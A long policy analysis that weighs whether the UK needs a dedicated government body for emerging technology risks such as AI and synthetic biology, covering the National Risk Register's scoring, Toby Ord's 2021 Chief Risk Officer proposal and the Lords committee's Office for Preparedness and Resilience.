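# A dedicated government body for emerging technology risk: the case for and against one in the UK

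## How the UK government assesses risk, and what a dedicated body could do

A dedicated body for emerging technology risk would be a permanent public organisation, with its own staff and remit, that works on possible serious harms from technologies whose capabilities or uses are still changing. The usual examples are advanced AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms and genetic material). Its proponents mostly worry about extreme risks, meaning very large national or global losses, usually with a low or unknown probability in any one year. The UK has no general body of this kind, but it has an elaborate system for assessing national risks of every sort, from floods to terrorism. It also has the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models and which ministers moved into the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Whether the UK needs anything more depends a good deal on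 how well the general system handles a technology like AI.

### How a risk gets its score

The core of the system is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of the most serious acute risks to the UK and its interests overseas. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, maintains it and publishes an open version, the National Risk Register. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that the new edition added a risk of interference in the democratic process and removed disruption to Russian gas supplies, because the UK has reduced its dependence on that gas.

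Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for the risk scores the scenario out of five for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment.

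| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic |

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population develops symptoms. Severe space weather also had a 5–25% chance of occurring over five years in the 2025 assessment, according to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

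These scales don't distinguish well between extreme risks. The lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2% over five years, or roughly one in 2,500 a year, so an event with a yearly chance of one in 3,000 gets the same likelihood score as one with a chance of one in a million. The highest impact score is 5, so a national power cut and a disaster many times worse would both count as catastrophic.

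The *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (UK government, 2025), the strategy for the whole system, describes eight standing panels of outside specialists, each with an independent chair, that challenge the departments' figures. It adds that officials now revise the assessment several times a year. The reliance on one scenario per risk is a known weakness. Before Covid-19, the government had built its pandemic scenario around influenza. Mfon Akpan of the National Audit Office told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that a reasonable worst case does not give planners a full enough set of scenarios for extreme circumstances. Officials seem to accept at least part of this. The Cabinet Office's one-year progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), promises a review of the method that would consider multiple scenarios, with changes from 2027.

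### Acute and chronic risks

This scoring applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. The government separately treats chronic risks, which build up over years and erode the economy, security or way of life. Its list of chronic risks includes climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which ministers published alongside the Resilience Action Plan, covers 26 chronic risks but does not score their likelihood or impact. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which compiled it, judged that probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. They gathered evidence on the current state of each risk, used scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each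 other.

The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. It is useful for seeing how risks are connected, but much less useful for planning. Officials preparing for river flooding can use the scenario of a two-week flood in a large urban area to estimate how many people would need shelter, but they cannot get an equivalent number from the AI entry.

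The two lists are linked in one way. Whenever a department updates an acute risk, it must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in it or make it worse.

### Who owns a risk

Every risk in the assessment has a lead government department, which scores it and makes sure there are plans for response and recovery. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) leads on flooding, and the Department of Health and Social Care leads on pandemics. Each department's secretary of state and most senior official answer to Parliament for this work. The reasoning is that the department that deals with a sector every day understands it best and already has the powers to act.

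The Cabinet Office now co-leads on whole-system risks, which are too broad for one department to handle, according to a UK government update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The COBR Directorate does this work. It was formed in 2025 from the teams for long-term resilience and crisis response. The Cabinet Office and the lead departments co-chair boards on several catastrophic risks, and disputes go to the National Security Council's ministerial sub-committee on resilience. In a national power cut, for instance, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, while the health and education departments looked after their own sectors. The Cabinet Office would pool information, obtain decisions from ministers and tell the public what to do.

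Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, wanted the government to abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies. Baroness Finn pressed ministers on this in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers kept the model, arguing that duplicating its responsibilities at the centre would make it unclear who was dealing with whom. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office gave the Lords committee a more measured criticism. She saw real benefit in having one accountable owner for each risk, but said things can "slip through the cracks" as the work passes from the Cabinet Office to a department, then often to an agency, and then to local responders.

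### One AI risk in the system

Suppose criminals or a hostile state use AI to break into a water company's control systems. The 2026 register has a new entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, summarises the entry's scenario, in which an attacker plants destructive malware, the company can no longer see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. The likelihood is 5–25% and the impact is moderate, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

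AI is treated here as a factor that changes the likelihood of an attack, and has no entry of its own. According to the UK government's guide, AI can automate attacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled attackers. The lead department has to judge how far that should change the 5–25% figure. By the logic of the rule, that would be Defra, which oversees the water industry, so its officials need a view on what this year's AI models can do to industrial control software. The people who know most about this work outside Defra, in the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the AI companies.

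An actual attack would soon create emergencies for the health and education departments too, because hospitals, schools and care homes struggle to function without water. The register rates a general failure of water infrastructure as catastrophic, two steps above the cyber entry, and an attack that caused a failure that severe would probably pass the thresholds at which the Cabinet Office leads the response.

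It is fairly clear, then, who would handle the water, but less clear who handles the AI. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that these scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that AI features in the National Risk Register as a chronic risk. That classification is an odd fit, because a loss-of-control accident could be sudden and could need an emergency response, which are the marks of an acute risk by the government's own definition.

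### Why new technologies fit badly

Flooding suits the scoring method because it has long records, well-understood physics and a public agency that maps the areas at risk. Akpan told the Lords committee that government handles well-known risks of that sort very well but tends to struggle with novel ones. AI has no run of past disasters from which to estimate a frequency. The UK government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* found the implications hard to assess, partly because experts had no agreed way to measure and compare models, and it looked no further ahead than 2025.

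Speed is also a problem. The UK government's chronic risks study says the computing used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, but ministers plan the next edition only before the end of the Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The Government Office for Science had to redo its own work for the same reason in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It developed a first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and released a new set in July 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five new scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Scenarios are useful when nobody can defend a probability, but they don't show a minister whether AI deserves more money than flood defences, as a ranking is meant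 to do. Rolling updates to the main assessment help with speed, but they cover only the risks listed in it and look only two to five years ahead, which critics consider too short.

Ownership is another difficulty. The AI entry has links to organised crime, fraud, disinformation, cyber attack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. These risks concern several departments, but the entry itself does not assign AI to any of them.

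The last problem is access to information. The Environment Agency can survey a flood plain itself, but the few companies that build frontier AI learn what a new model can do before any official does, unless they let a public body test it first.

The case for a new organisation remains unsettled, because a proper AI entry in the existing assessment, or a legal right to information from developers, might deal with much of the problem. What a new body could add depends on which job it has.

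### Five jobs for a risk body

Proposals often don't distinguish between five kinds of work: assessing risks, coordinating departments, auditing preparedness, regulating firms and responding to emergencies. These tasks require different powers, and some of them conflict with each other.

An assessor works out what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It needs specialists, security clearance, access to information that departments and companies would sometimes rather withhold, and enough independence to report findings its minister dislikes. It does not need the power to give orders. A department that scores its own risks may be tempted to score them too low, which saves work, or too high, which may attract money. The expert panels are there partly to correct for this.

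Distance from ministers, by contrast, would weaken a coordinator. A coordinator has to settle which department does what and chase the ones that fall behind, and the authority to do that comes from ministers, above all the prime minister. In *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained of "dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks" that mostly do not connect, and proposed a more senior minister as the remedy.

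Independence matters most in audit, which means checking whether the plans would work. An auditor needs the right to see documents and question officials, the freedom to publish, and a budget and leadership that the departments under audit cannot control. Risk managers often describe three lines of defence, in which one group owns the risk, a second oversees and challenges the first, and a third independently checks both. The UK government used a similar three-tier model in its Resilience Action Plan and conceded that its arrangements covered the first two tiers and only began to address the third.

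The government has since added more checks. A new team, supported by the Government Office for Science, "red-teamed" (looked for faults in) the 2026 assessment of 23 national response capabilities. Ministers rejected the independent statutory body that the Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended and chose expert panels with outside chairs instead, which the Cabinet Office piloted in December 2025. These checks are real, but the panels meet on the Cabinet Office's instruction, through a UK Resilience Academy that the contractor Serco runs on its behalf, and give their recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The National Audit Office is outside government, but its main concern is value for money. A witness before a UK Parliament committee wanted outside experts who answer to Parliament. In a July 2026 speech carried by Westminster Brief, a peer proposed an arm's-length body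 (a public organisation with some independence from ministers) similar to the Climate Change Committee, which reports on progress towards the UK's emissions targets.

To regulate companies, a body needs powers from an Act of Parliament to demand information, set conditions, inspect, and fine or stop a firm. It also needs some independence from both the industry and ministers who want the industry to grow. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a modest precedent because it requires utilities to share information with the main emergency responders, but it places no such duty on AI developers. Regulation can also make assessment harder. A company that volunteers an unreleased model for testing may become more wary if the testers can fine it, although a legal power to demand the model would make the company's goodwill less important.

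Emergency response takes speed, people, money and the authority to command them. Elected ministers have to answer for decisions made in an emergency, sometimes within hours, so independence from ministers would be a disadvantage for a body leading the response. The government relied on this point in 2025 when it rejected the statutory body proposed by the Inquiry, arguing that it could not outsource responsibility for its response plans and preparations. This is a strong argument against an independent responder, but a much weaker one against an independent auditor, which would leave the plans with the departments responsible for them.

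One organisation could do several of these jobs, but some are awkward to combine. For example, a body that coordinated preparations and then audited them would be assessing its own work.

The main proposals and bodies, by date:

- 1972: the US Congress creates the Office of Technology Assessment, and ends its funding in 1995.
- 2021: a UK proposal calls for a government Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Risk Management.
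- December 2021: a House of Lords committee proposes an Office for Preparedness and Resilience.
- 2022: the US Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.
- 2023: the UK founds the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.
- From 2023: campaigners and parliamentarians call for an independent AI watchdog or regulator.
- February 2024: Japan launches its own AI Safety Institute.
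- July 2024: the Covid-19 Inquiry recommends an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness.
- July 2026: the AI Security Institute moves to the Cabinet Office.
- November 2026: the Lords National Resilience Committee calls for a Cabinet minister for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer.

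## The 2021 proposal for a Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Risk Management

The first UK proposal for a general body came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on threats to human survival. In January 2021 he submitted *Three lines of defence* as written evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. That spring he turned it into a working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021). In June, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, made the plan part of a wider programme.

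The proposal's diagnosis of the problem came largely from Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose work Ord excerpted. They rated the UK's risk management as good by international standards, but thought that the National Security Risk Assessment left out improbable and emerging risks and relied too heavily on recent events. The last public risk register before Covid-19 estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Ord added that officials listed volcanic ash only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence of the danger dated back to the 1700s. Hilton and Baylon also found no set process, expert group or oversight mechanism for checking that departments' plans were adequate. For example, the pandemic influenza strategy had no plan for a lockdown.

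Ord's motive was broader. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) over the next century at about one in six. His estimate was one in ten for a catastrophe caused by AI that is not aligned with human aims, and one in 30 for one caused by engineered pandemics. In his evidence he called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ.

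### The three lines of defence in business

Ord took his structure from large companies, especially banks. In a bank, the first line is the traders and their managers, who take risks to earn money and must control those risks. The second is a risk or compliance department, which both helps and challenges the traders, and the third is internal audit. As Schuett explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), traders and risk staff both belong to management, while the auditors report to the board of directors. The board delegates the running of the company to managers and uses the auditors to check how well they run it.

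Nobody is sure where the model began. Schuett mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s, and lists a 2003 report by the UK's Financial Services Authority among the earliest explicit mentions. It spread quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. According to *The 3 Lines Model* (2023) by FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, the auditors' professional institute codified the model in 2013. The institute revised it in 2020, dropping the word "defence" and putting more weight on the board, which has final responsibility for making the arrangement work.

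The model was not new to Whitehall either. The Treasury's guidance on risk, *The Orange Book* (2021), already had an annex on the three lines of defence when Ord was writing. The guidance applies the model within each public organisation, but Ord wanted to apply it to the government as a whole, with entire departments as the first line.

### Eight units inside departments

Ord accepted the rule that departments own their risks, and proposed to strengthen it with eight small Risk Ownership Units.

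| Unit | Proposed home | Posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or the new health protection agency | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 |
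| Extreme risks research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Extreme risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

The units would handle the day-to-day management of extreme risks and spread better habits through their departments. Ord insisted that they be "completely embedded" there, and that colleagues should not see them as outposts of a central risk office. The AI unit would promote safety research, track progress in the technology and bring technical experts into government. The biological unit would consider weapons as well as natural pandemics, and would press for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

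The AI unit has a head, an official who liaises with the central risk office and another who liaises with the rest of the department. It has no post for a technical specialist, whereas the biological unit has two officials for particular projects, such as DNA screening. Ord budgeted separately for AI experts elsewhere in government, but the unit responsible for AI risk would have had to get its technical knowledge from outside.

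### The Chief Risk Officer and the Office

The units would answer, through their departments, to a Chief Risk Officer with specialist experience and an Office for Risk Management. The Office would have 11 people, including the Chief Risk Officer. Five of the staff would each link the Office to one or more of the units, including one official for AI and one for biosecurity. The yearly cost would be £999,000, with a salary of £120,000 for the Chief Risk Officer.

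The Chief Risk Officer would be responsible overall for risk management across government, assign each risk to a minister, and hold that minister to account for the response. The Office would check departments' plans and help improve them. It would also run regular vulnerability assessments of how strong the existing defences are and how fast a threat would develop, as well as how likely it is.

Ord wanted the officer to report to both the Cabinet Secretary, who is the most senior civil servant, and a new Oversight Committee. The arrangement resembles that in many companies, where the risk chief reports to the chief executive and to the chair of the board's risk committee. He wanted the Office to be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then ran emergency planning, but also a non-departmental public body, at some distance from ministers. It's hard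 to see how it could be both, because a coordinator at a distance from ministers would have little standing to tell them which risks they are responsible for.

The Treasury has since set up a more modest body, the Risk Centre of Excellence. According to the National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023), the centre set out a strategy in 2022 to strengthen leadership, collaboration, skills and professionalism in risk management across government. Its aims do not include assigning risks to ministers.

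### The National Extreme Risks Institute

For the independent check, Ord proposed a National Extreme Risks Institute, legally separate from government and free to raise its own money. Its 13 staff would include six subject experts, one each for AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the electrical grid and the government's handling of extreme risks. The others would run the organisation, raise funds and deal with the public. The institute would cost £1.02 million a year.

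The Institute would audit and advise, sending its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who would be responsible for carrying them out. Ord and colleagues later proposed that it also make its own assessments of extreme risks, much as an independent institute does in Switzerland, and point out risks that no secretary of state clearly owned. It would also publish a major report alongside each National Security Risk Assessment and each Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Its experts would have security clearance to read confidential material.

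### What it would cost

The plan's three levels came to 48 posts and £4.12 million a year. Ord added £4.14 million a year for the Chief Risk Officer to start making changes, bringing the total to £8.26 million. More than half of the added money, £2.19 million, was for AI, mostly to pay for technical specialists across government and a six-person team to monitor progress in the field. These are minimum figures, because Ord took salaries from the lower end of civil service pay bands (the Institute's only AI expert would have earned £49,700) and left several expensive items for the new units to cost.

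The plan's cost is tiny compared with the losses in question. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that the pandemic had added £339 billion to the forecast government deficit for 2020–21. The whole plan would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a loss that size by about one in 41,000. That is a very small reduction, and the calculation does not depend on Ord's estimates of existential risk. But many other £8 million programmes would also pass this test, so it gives a minister little reason to choose this one.

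### From a security adviser to a risk officer

The versions have much in common, including the eight units, the £8.26 million budget and the Institute. They differ mainly in who runs the Office and who has power over whom.

| | Evidence, January 2021 | Working paper, spring 2021 | *Future Proof*, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the Office | Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks | Chief Risk Officer | Chief Risk Officer |
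| Stated power to assign risks to ministers | No | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Risk Assessment | Moves to the new deputy | No explicit transfer | No explicit transfer |
| Head of the Office reports to | Cabinet Secretary and Oversight Committee | Cabinet Secretary and Oversight Committee | Head of a department and Oversight Committee |
| Chair of the Oversight Committee | Head of the Institute | Head of the Institute | Head of the Institute or a parliamentarian |
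| Institute accountable to Parliament | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

A Deputy National Security Adviser would have joined an existing hierarchy close to the prime minister. Ord proposed in his evidence that the deputy also take over the team that compiled the National Security Risk Assessment, so the deputy could have added a neglected risk to the list without persuading anyone else. A Chief Risk Officer would start in a weaker position in Whitehall but have a wider job, because the title covers every kind of risk and calls for a professional risk manager.

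The security post had drawbacks. A deputy would normally answer to the National Security Adviser, who does not appear in Ord's reporting lines. Ord also wanted someone who cared more about extreme risks than about short-term emergencies, but a national security team has to handle emergencies most weeks. The later versions deal with this by creating a separate office with written powers. However, Future Proof weakens the post a little by having its holder report to a departmental head, such as a permanent secretary, instead of the Cabinet Secretary.

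The evidence also included an offer that Ord dropped from the working paper. Philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. Private money could have started the plan sooner, but a public auditor that depends on a few donors is not fully independent either. Ord and colleagues preferred an endowment, which would protect the Institute from later spending cuts.

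### AI and biosecurity in Future Proof

Ord and colleagues rated the government's attention to AI amber, meaning some but limited focus, and its attention to biosecurity between amber and red. Their proposed remedies included several new or larger institutions.

For AI, they proposed that the government spend £600,000 a year on measuring progress in the technology and anticipating its effects. A new team could do this at the Alan Turing Institute or at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Alternatively, ministers could expand the monitoring the Centre already did. A further £1.5 million a year would bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, on the model of TechCongress, a US scheme that places technologists with members of Congress. They also proposed specialist posts in the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the business department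 and the data protection regulator.

A Defence Software Safety Authority would regulate military systems that use AI. Ord's working paper had estimated its cost at £538,000 a year, and Future Proof put it at £5 million, so these early figures were rough. The largest item was a pool of computing power for safety research and socially useful projects, at about £35 million a year, four times the cost of the whole risk structure.

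On biosecurity, Ord and colleagues mainly wanted one body to prepare for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. A parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, but the government had not accepted the idea. Ord and colleagues still preferred a new centre, at £1 million a year, but would have accepted giving the job to the UK Health Security Agency. They also proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring officials, scientists and companies together, a liaison officer between biologists and the security services, and rules requiring gene synthesis companies to screen their orders.

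A government could have set up the proposed AI monitoring team and biosecurity centre without appointing a Chief Risk Officer or changing the rest of the system.

### A warning about AI and biological weapons

Suppose an AI company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives a person with little training substantial help in planning a biological attack. The company tells the government.

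Under Ord's design, the warning would go to the AI unit in the business department, whose three officials would call the biological unit in the health department. Two ministers would then share responsibility for the problem, so the Chief Risk Officer could make one of them, say the health secretary, responsible for the response and set a deadline for a plan. The AI unit would find out how good the company's tests were and which safeguards it could add. The biological unit would ask gene synthesis companies to tighten their screening, since an attacker would probably still need to obtain materials.

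The AI and biosecurity officials in the Office for Risk Management would then challenge the plan. They might ask whether anyone outside the company had repeated the tests, how many DNA suppliers screened their orders, and what would happen if a rival released a similar model next month. If the answers were poor, the Chief Risk Officer could send the plan back or take the dispute to the Cabinet Secretary.

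The Institute would check both the departments and the Office. Its AI and biosecurity experts might find, for example, that the health department had relied on the company's word and that the Office had not objected. Under the working paper's proposal, the Institute would report this to the Chief Risk Officer, who would then decide how to respond to criticism of their own Office. The head of the Institute could raise it again as chair of the Oversight Committee. The Future Proof version is better on this point because the Institute would be accountable to Parliament and could take its findings there.

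The example also shows gaps in Ord's plan. None of the eight units is in the Home Office, which leads on terrorism, and nobody in the structure could make the company share its test results or delay the release. The plan would improve how the government responds to a warning, but the government would still rely on the company to give one voluntarily.

### What happened to the model in banks

Ord called the three lines model best practice in industry, but the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the failures behind the financial crisis, had already judged it much more harshly. Its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, concluded that the model had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission found that the model had blurred responsibilities, that much of the work had become box-ticking, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to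 challenge the people making the money. Ord did not discuss these findings in either of his papers, though his demand for a very senior Chief Risk Officer with strong political support would address the point about status.

Academic critics have made similar points, which Schuett reviews, and several of them fit the 2021 plan closely:

- Managers in the first line often have more reason to seek profit than to reduce risk. Ord's AI unit would have been in the department responsible for helping business to grow.
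- Risk departments often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee. The Office would have had one policy official for AI.
- Risk staff may see only what the people they oversee choose to show them. The Office would have heard about AI mainly through the unit it was supposed to challenge.
- Extra layers cost money, and when several people are in charge, it may turn out that nobody is.

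Schuett replies that these are real defects in how organisations use the model, but not reasons to abandon it, and that practitioners have since improved it. FMSB similarly calls the model "a force for good" while conceding that it has contributed to isolated pockets of knowledge, disputed accountability and duplication. The Risk.net article *The three lines of defence* reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander have revised their frameworks, and that putting risk controllers among front-office staff has been costly and left the front office top-heavy.

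There is little evidence to settle the argument. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The closest evidence, which covers only internal audit, is a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The study is small and measures perceptions, but it provides more support for the independent check than for the other parts of the structure.

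Ord and colleagues answered one objection, that the new structure would become a silo. They replied that without a single responsible person, extreme risks are neglected in favour of urgent matters, and that the problem was "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". The staffing plan doesn't support that claim very well, since 17 of the 48 posts, judging by their titles, are mainly for coordination. FMSB warns that intermediate layers between the people who own risks and the people who oversee them can dilute responsibility. The dozen liaison officials in the units and their five counterparts in the Office could easily become such a layer.

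### Who plays the part of the board?

A company's chief risk officer ultimately works for a board that is responsible for all of the company's finances. If traders lose a billion pounds, the loss hurts the whole company, so the directors have good reason to overrule them. The board can also decide how much risk the company should take, and dismiss a chief executive who ignores its decisions.

A government department has a rough equivalent. Its accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, must make sure it manages its own risks. HM Treasury reminded accounting officers of this duty in a 2023 letter, *Risk Control Framework*. The undated official *Assurance frameworks guide* describes accounting officers and departmental boards reporting on risk to Parliament. This is probably why the model fits a department more easily than it fits the government as a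 whole.

It is harder to find an equivalent of the board across departments. In the example of the AI warning, the business department would get the credit for a thriving AI industry, while the health service would bear much of the cost of an attack. The Cabinet could weigh one against the other, but its members run the departments that own the risks, so this board would consist largely of the first line. The Treasury sees the whole budget, but most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on the public and never appears in the government's accounts. Ord's Oversight Committee would give the Chief Risk Officer an independent body to report to, but it could not move money between departments or dismiss a minister. The prime minister can do both, so the officer's power to assign risks would last only as long as the prime minister supported it.

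Parliament is the closest equivalent to a board in one respect, because ministers answer to it and it can bring down a government. It can't run departments, but it can receive an auditor's report and question the people responsible. The business analogy therefore supports the Institute, in its Future Proof form, more than it supports the Chief Risk Officer. Ord and colleagues mentioned a lighter option, extending the National Audit Office's remit, but objected that the office would lack expertise in extreme risks. On Ord's figures, the Institute's six subject experts would cost about £474,000 a year, and the National Audit Office could presumably hire them too.

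## The Lords' proposed Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and the government's refusal

Ord had sent his evidence to a temporary House of Lords select committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had proposed the inquiry after the chaotic early months of the pandemic, and Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, chaired it. Between November 2020 and June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. Ministers agreed with the principle in March 2022 and promised to consider the idea further. In January 2023 they told the Lords that they had not chosen to create a new body.

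### What the committee found wrong

The committee was harshest about secrecy. Officials kept two versions of the National Security Risk Assessment, at different levels of classification. Nine expert groups reviewed parts of it, but outsiders could not easily find out who sat on them. The chair of the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that checks some of the entries, said that some of its agencies lacked the security clearance to read everything they were supposed to review. Leigh Pomlett, a witness from the supply chain industry, did not know the government had a risk register. Committee members saw the less secret version of the assessment in June 2021 and concluded that much of it should be public. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, partly agreed with the critics and told the committee that finding genuinely independent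 challenge was probably the highest priority for the next edition.

The next complaint was that the assessment at the time looked only two years ahead for every risk. Hargreaves defended this by pointing out, correctly, that uncertainty grows over longer periods. But Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer".

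The length of the assessment window matters most for risks that are growing. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of starting this year and that chance doubles every year, while a severe storm has a steady 0.5% chance. Over two years the storm is about three times as likely as the pandemic (1% against 0.3%), but over five years the pandemic is more likely (3.1% against 2.5%). A minister with only the two-year figures would prepare for the storm first, and might have little time left to prepare for the pandemic when the ranking changed. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute called the rate at which a risk grows its "velocity" and wanted officials to examine it too. The committee proposed a five-year window with yearly updates, and a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious ones.

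The likelihood estimates for unlikely disasters were also poor. The committee thought many of them were uncertain by at least a factor of ten, which was a whole point on the scale used at the time, so a risk could easily be scored a point too low. Funding was probably the bigger problem. Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, of Cambridge University, pointed out that any one of these disasters is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term, so no government has much incentive to prepare for it. Treasury rules also discourage preparation, because they give future benefits less weight than present ones. The committee cited research estimating that the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the cost. That research concerns disasters and climate adaptation, so it is weak evidence about what preparing for AI or engineered pathogens would save.

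Finally, nobody formally audited departments' plans. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could put pressure on a lagging department, but it could not scrutinise the plans or make departments work together. Hargreaves called the approach "carrot rather than stick". Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, gave the example of the Department for Education, which did not lead on pandemics and had no specific policy on how to respond to one. She also criticised Parliament, whose last report on pandemic risk was more than ten years old.

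### An office to set standards and audit departments

Some witnesses wanted a minister for resilience or an emergency planning agency. The committee decided that neither would solve the problem. It relied on Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister for national resilience, who argued that no such minister would ever have the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend money on something that was not happening. An outside office would not have that rank either. The committee therefore proposed that the Office list what the country needed and that the government base a spending target for resilience on that list.

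The proposal left much of the existing system in place.

| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Compile the National Security Risk Assessment | Civil Contingencies Secretariat, with departments, as before |
| Plan for each risk | Lead department, as before |
| Analyse how well prepared the UK is | The Office |
| Set standards of preparation and list the capabilities needed | The Office |
| Audit departments and report every year | The Office |
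| Commission research and convene expert groups on particular topics | The Office |
| Keep a digital library of lessons from exercises and emergencies | The Office |
| Give the Office independent challenge, oversight and strategic direction | A standing council of experts |
| Scrutinise risk planning for Parliament | A new joint committee of both Houses, with access to the classified assessment |

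The Lords committee's proposed Chief Risk Officer had the same title as Ord's but no power to assign risks to ministers. The role was much closer to that of Ord's proposed National Extreme Risks Institute. Unlike Ord, the committee gave no staffing plan or budget.

The recommendation was less clear about how independent the Office would be. The committee wanted a "non-departmental body", so the Office would have sat outside every department, including the Cabinet Office. Letwin had called for a body with powers in statute, but the committee's recommendation did not mention an Act of Parliament or specify who would appoint the Chief Risk Officer or set the budget. The committee also wanted ministers to sign off the annual audit reports before Parliament debated them. Read literally, this would let ministers hold up an audit of their own departments, though the committee may only have meant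 that ministers should have to respond. By the time of the Lords debate, Rees was saying that the committee had recommended a statutory, independent institute that reported to Parliament, which was a firmer design than the one it had published.

### The government agrees with the principle

The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) addressed 30 recommendations. It accepted nine outright, deferred one until a review had finished and refused two: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency. It agreed "with the principle" of the other 18, including the proposal for the Office, and often added that work was already under way. Several peers could therefore say afterwards that the government had accepted all but two of the committee's recommendations, although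 it had not agreed to create the Office.

Ministers gave three reasons for not creating the Office straight away. They were waiting for the Covid-19 Inquiry and for a review of crisis capabilities led by the top official at the Home Office. They said existing teams were working on the underlying problems, for example by preparing to pilot common standards for emergency preparedness. They also wanted any change to avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk".

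Only the accountability argument could justify a permanent refusal. It is a weak objection to an auditor, whose reports would make it easier to see which minister had failed, but a stronger objection to the Office's power to set standards. If the health department met the Office's standard for protective equipment and a pandemic then exhausted the stock, the health secretary could blame the standard. However, the government was developing its own standards for departments' crisis plans, which would give ministers much the same excuse.

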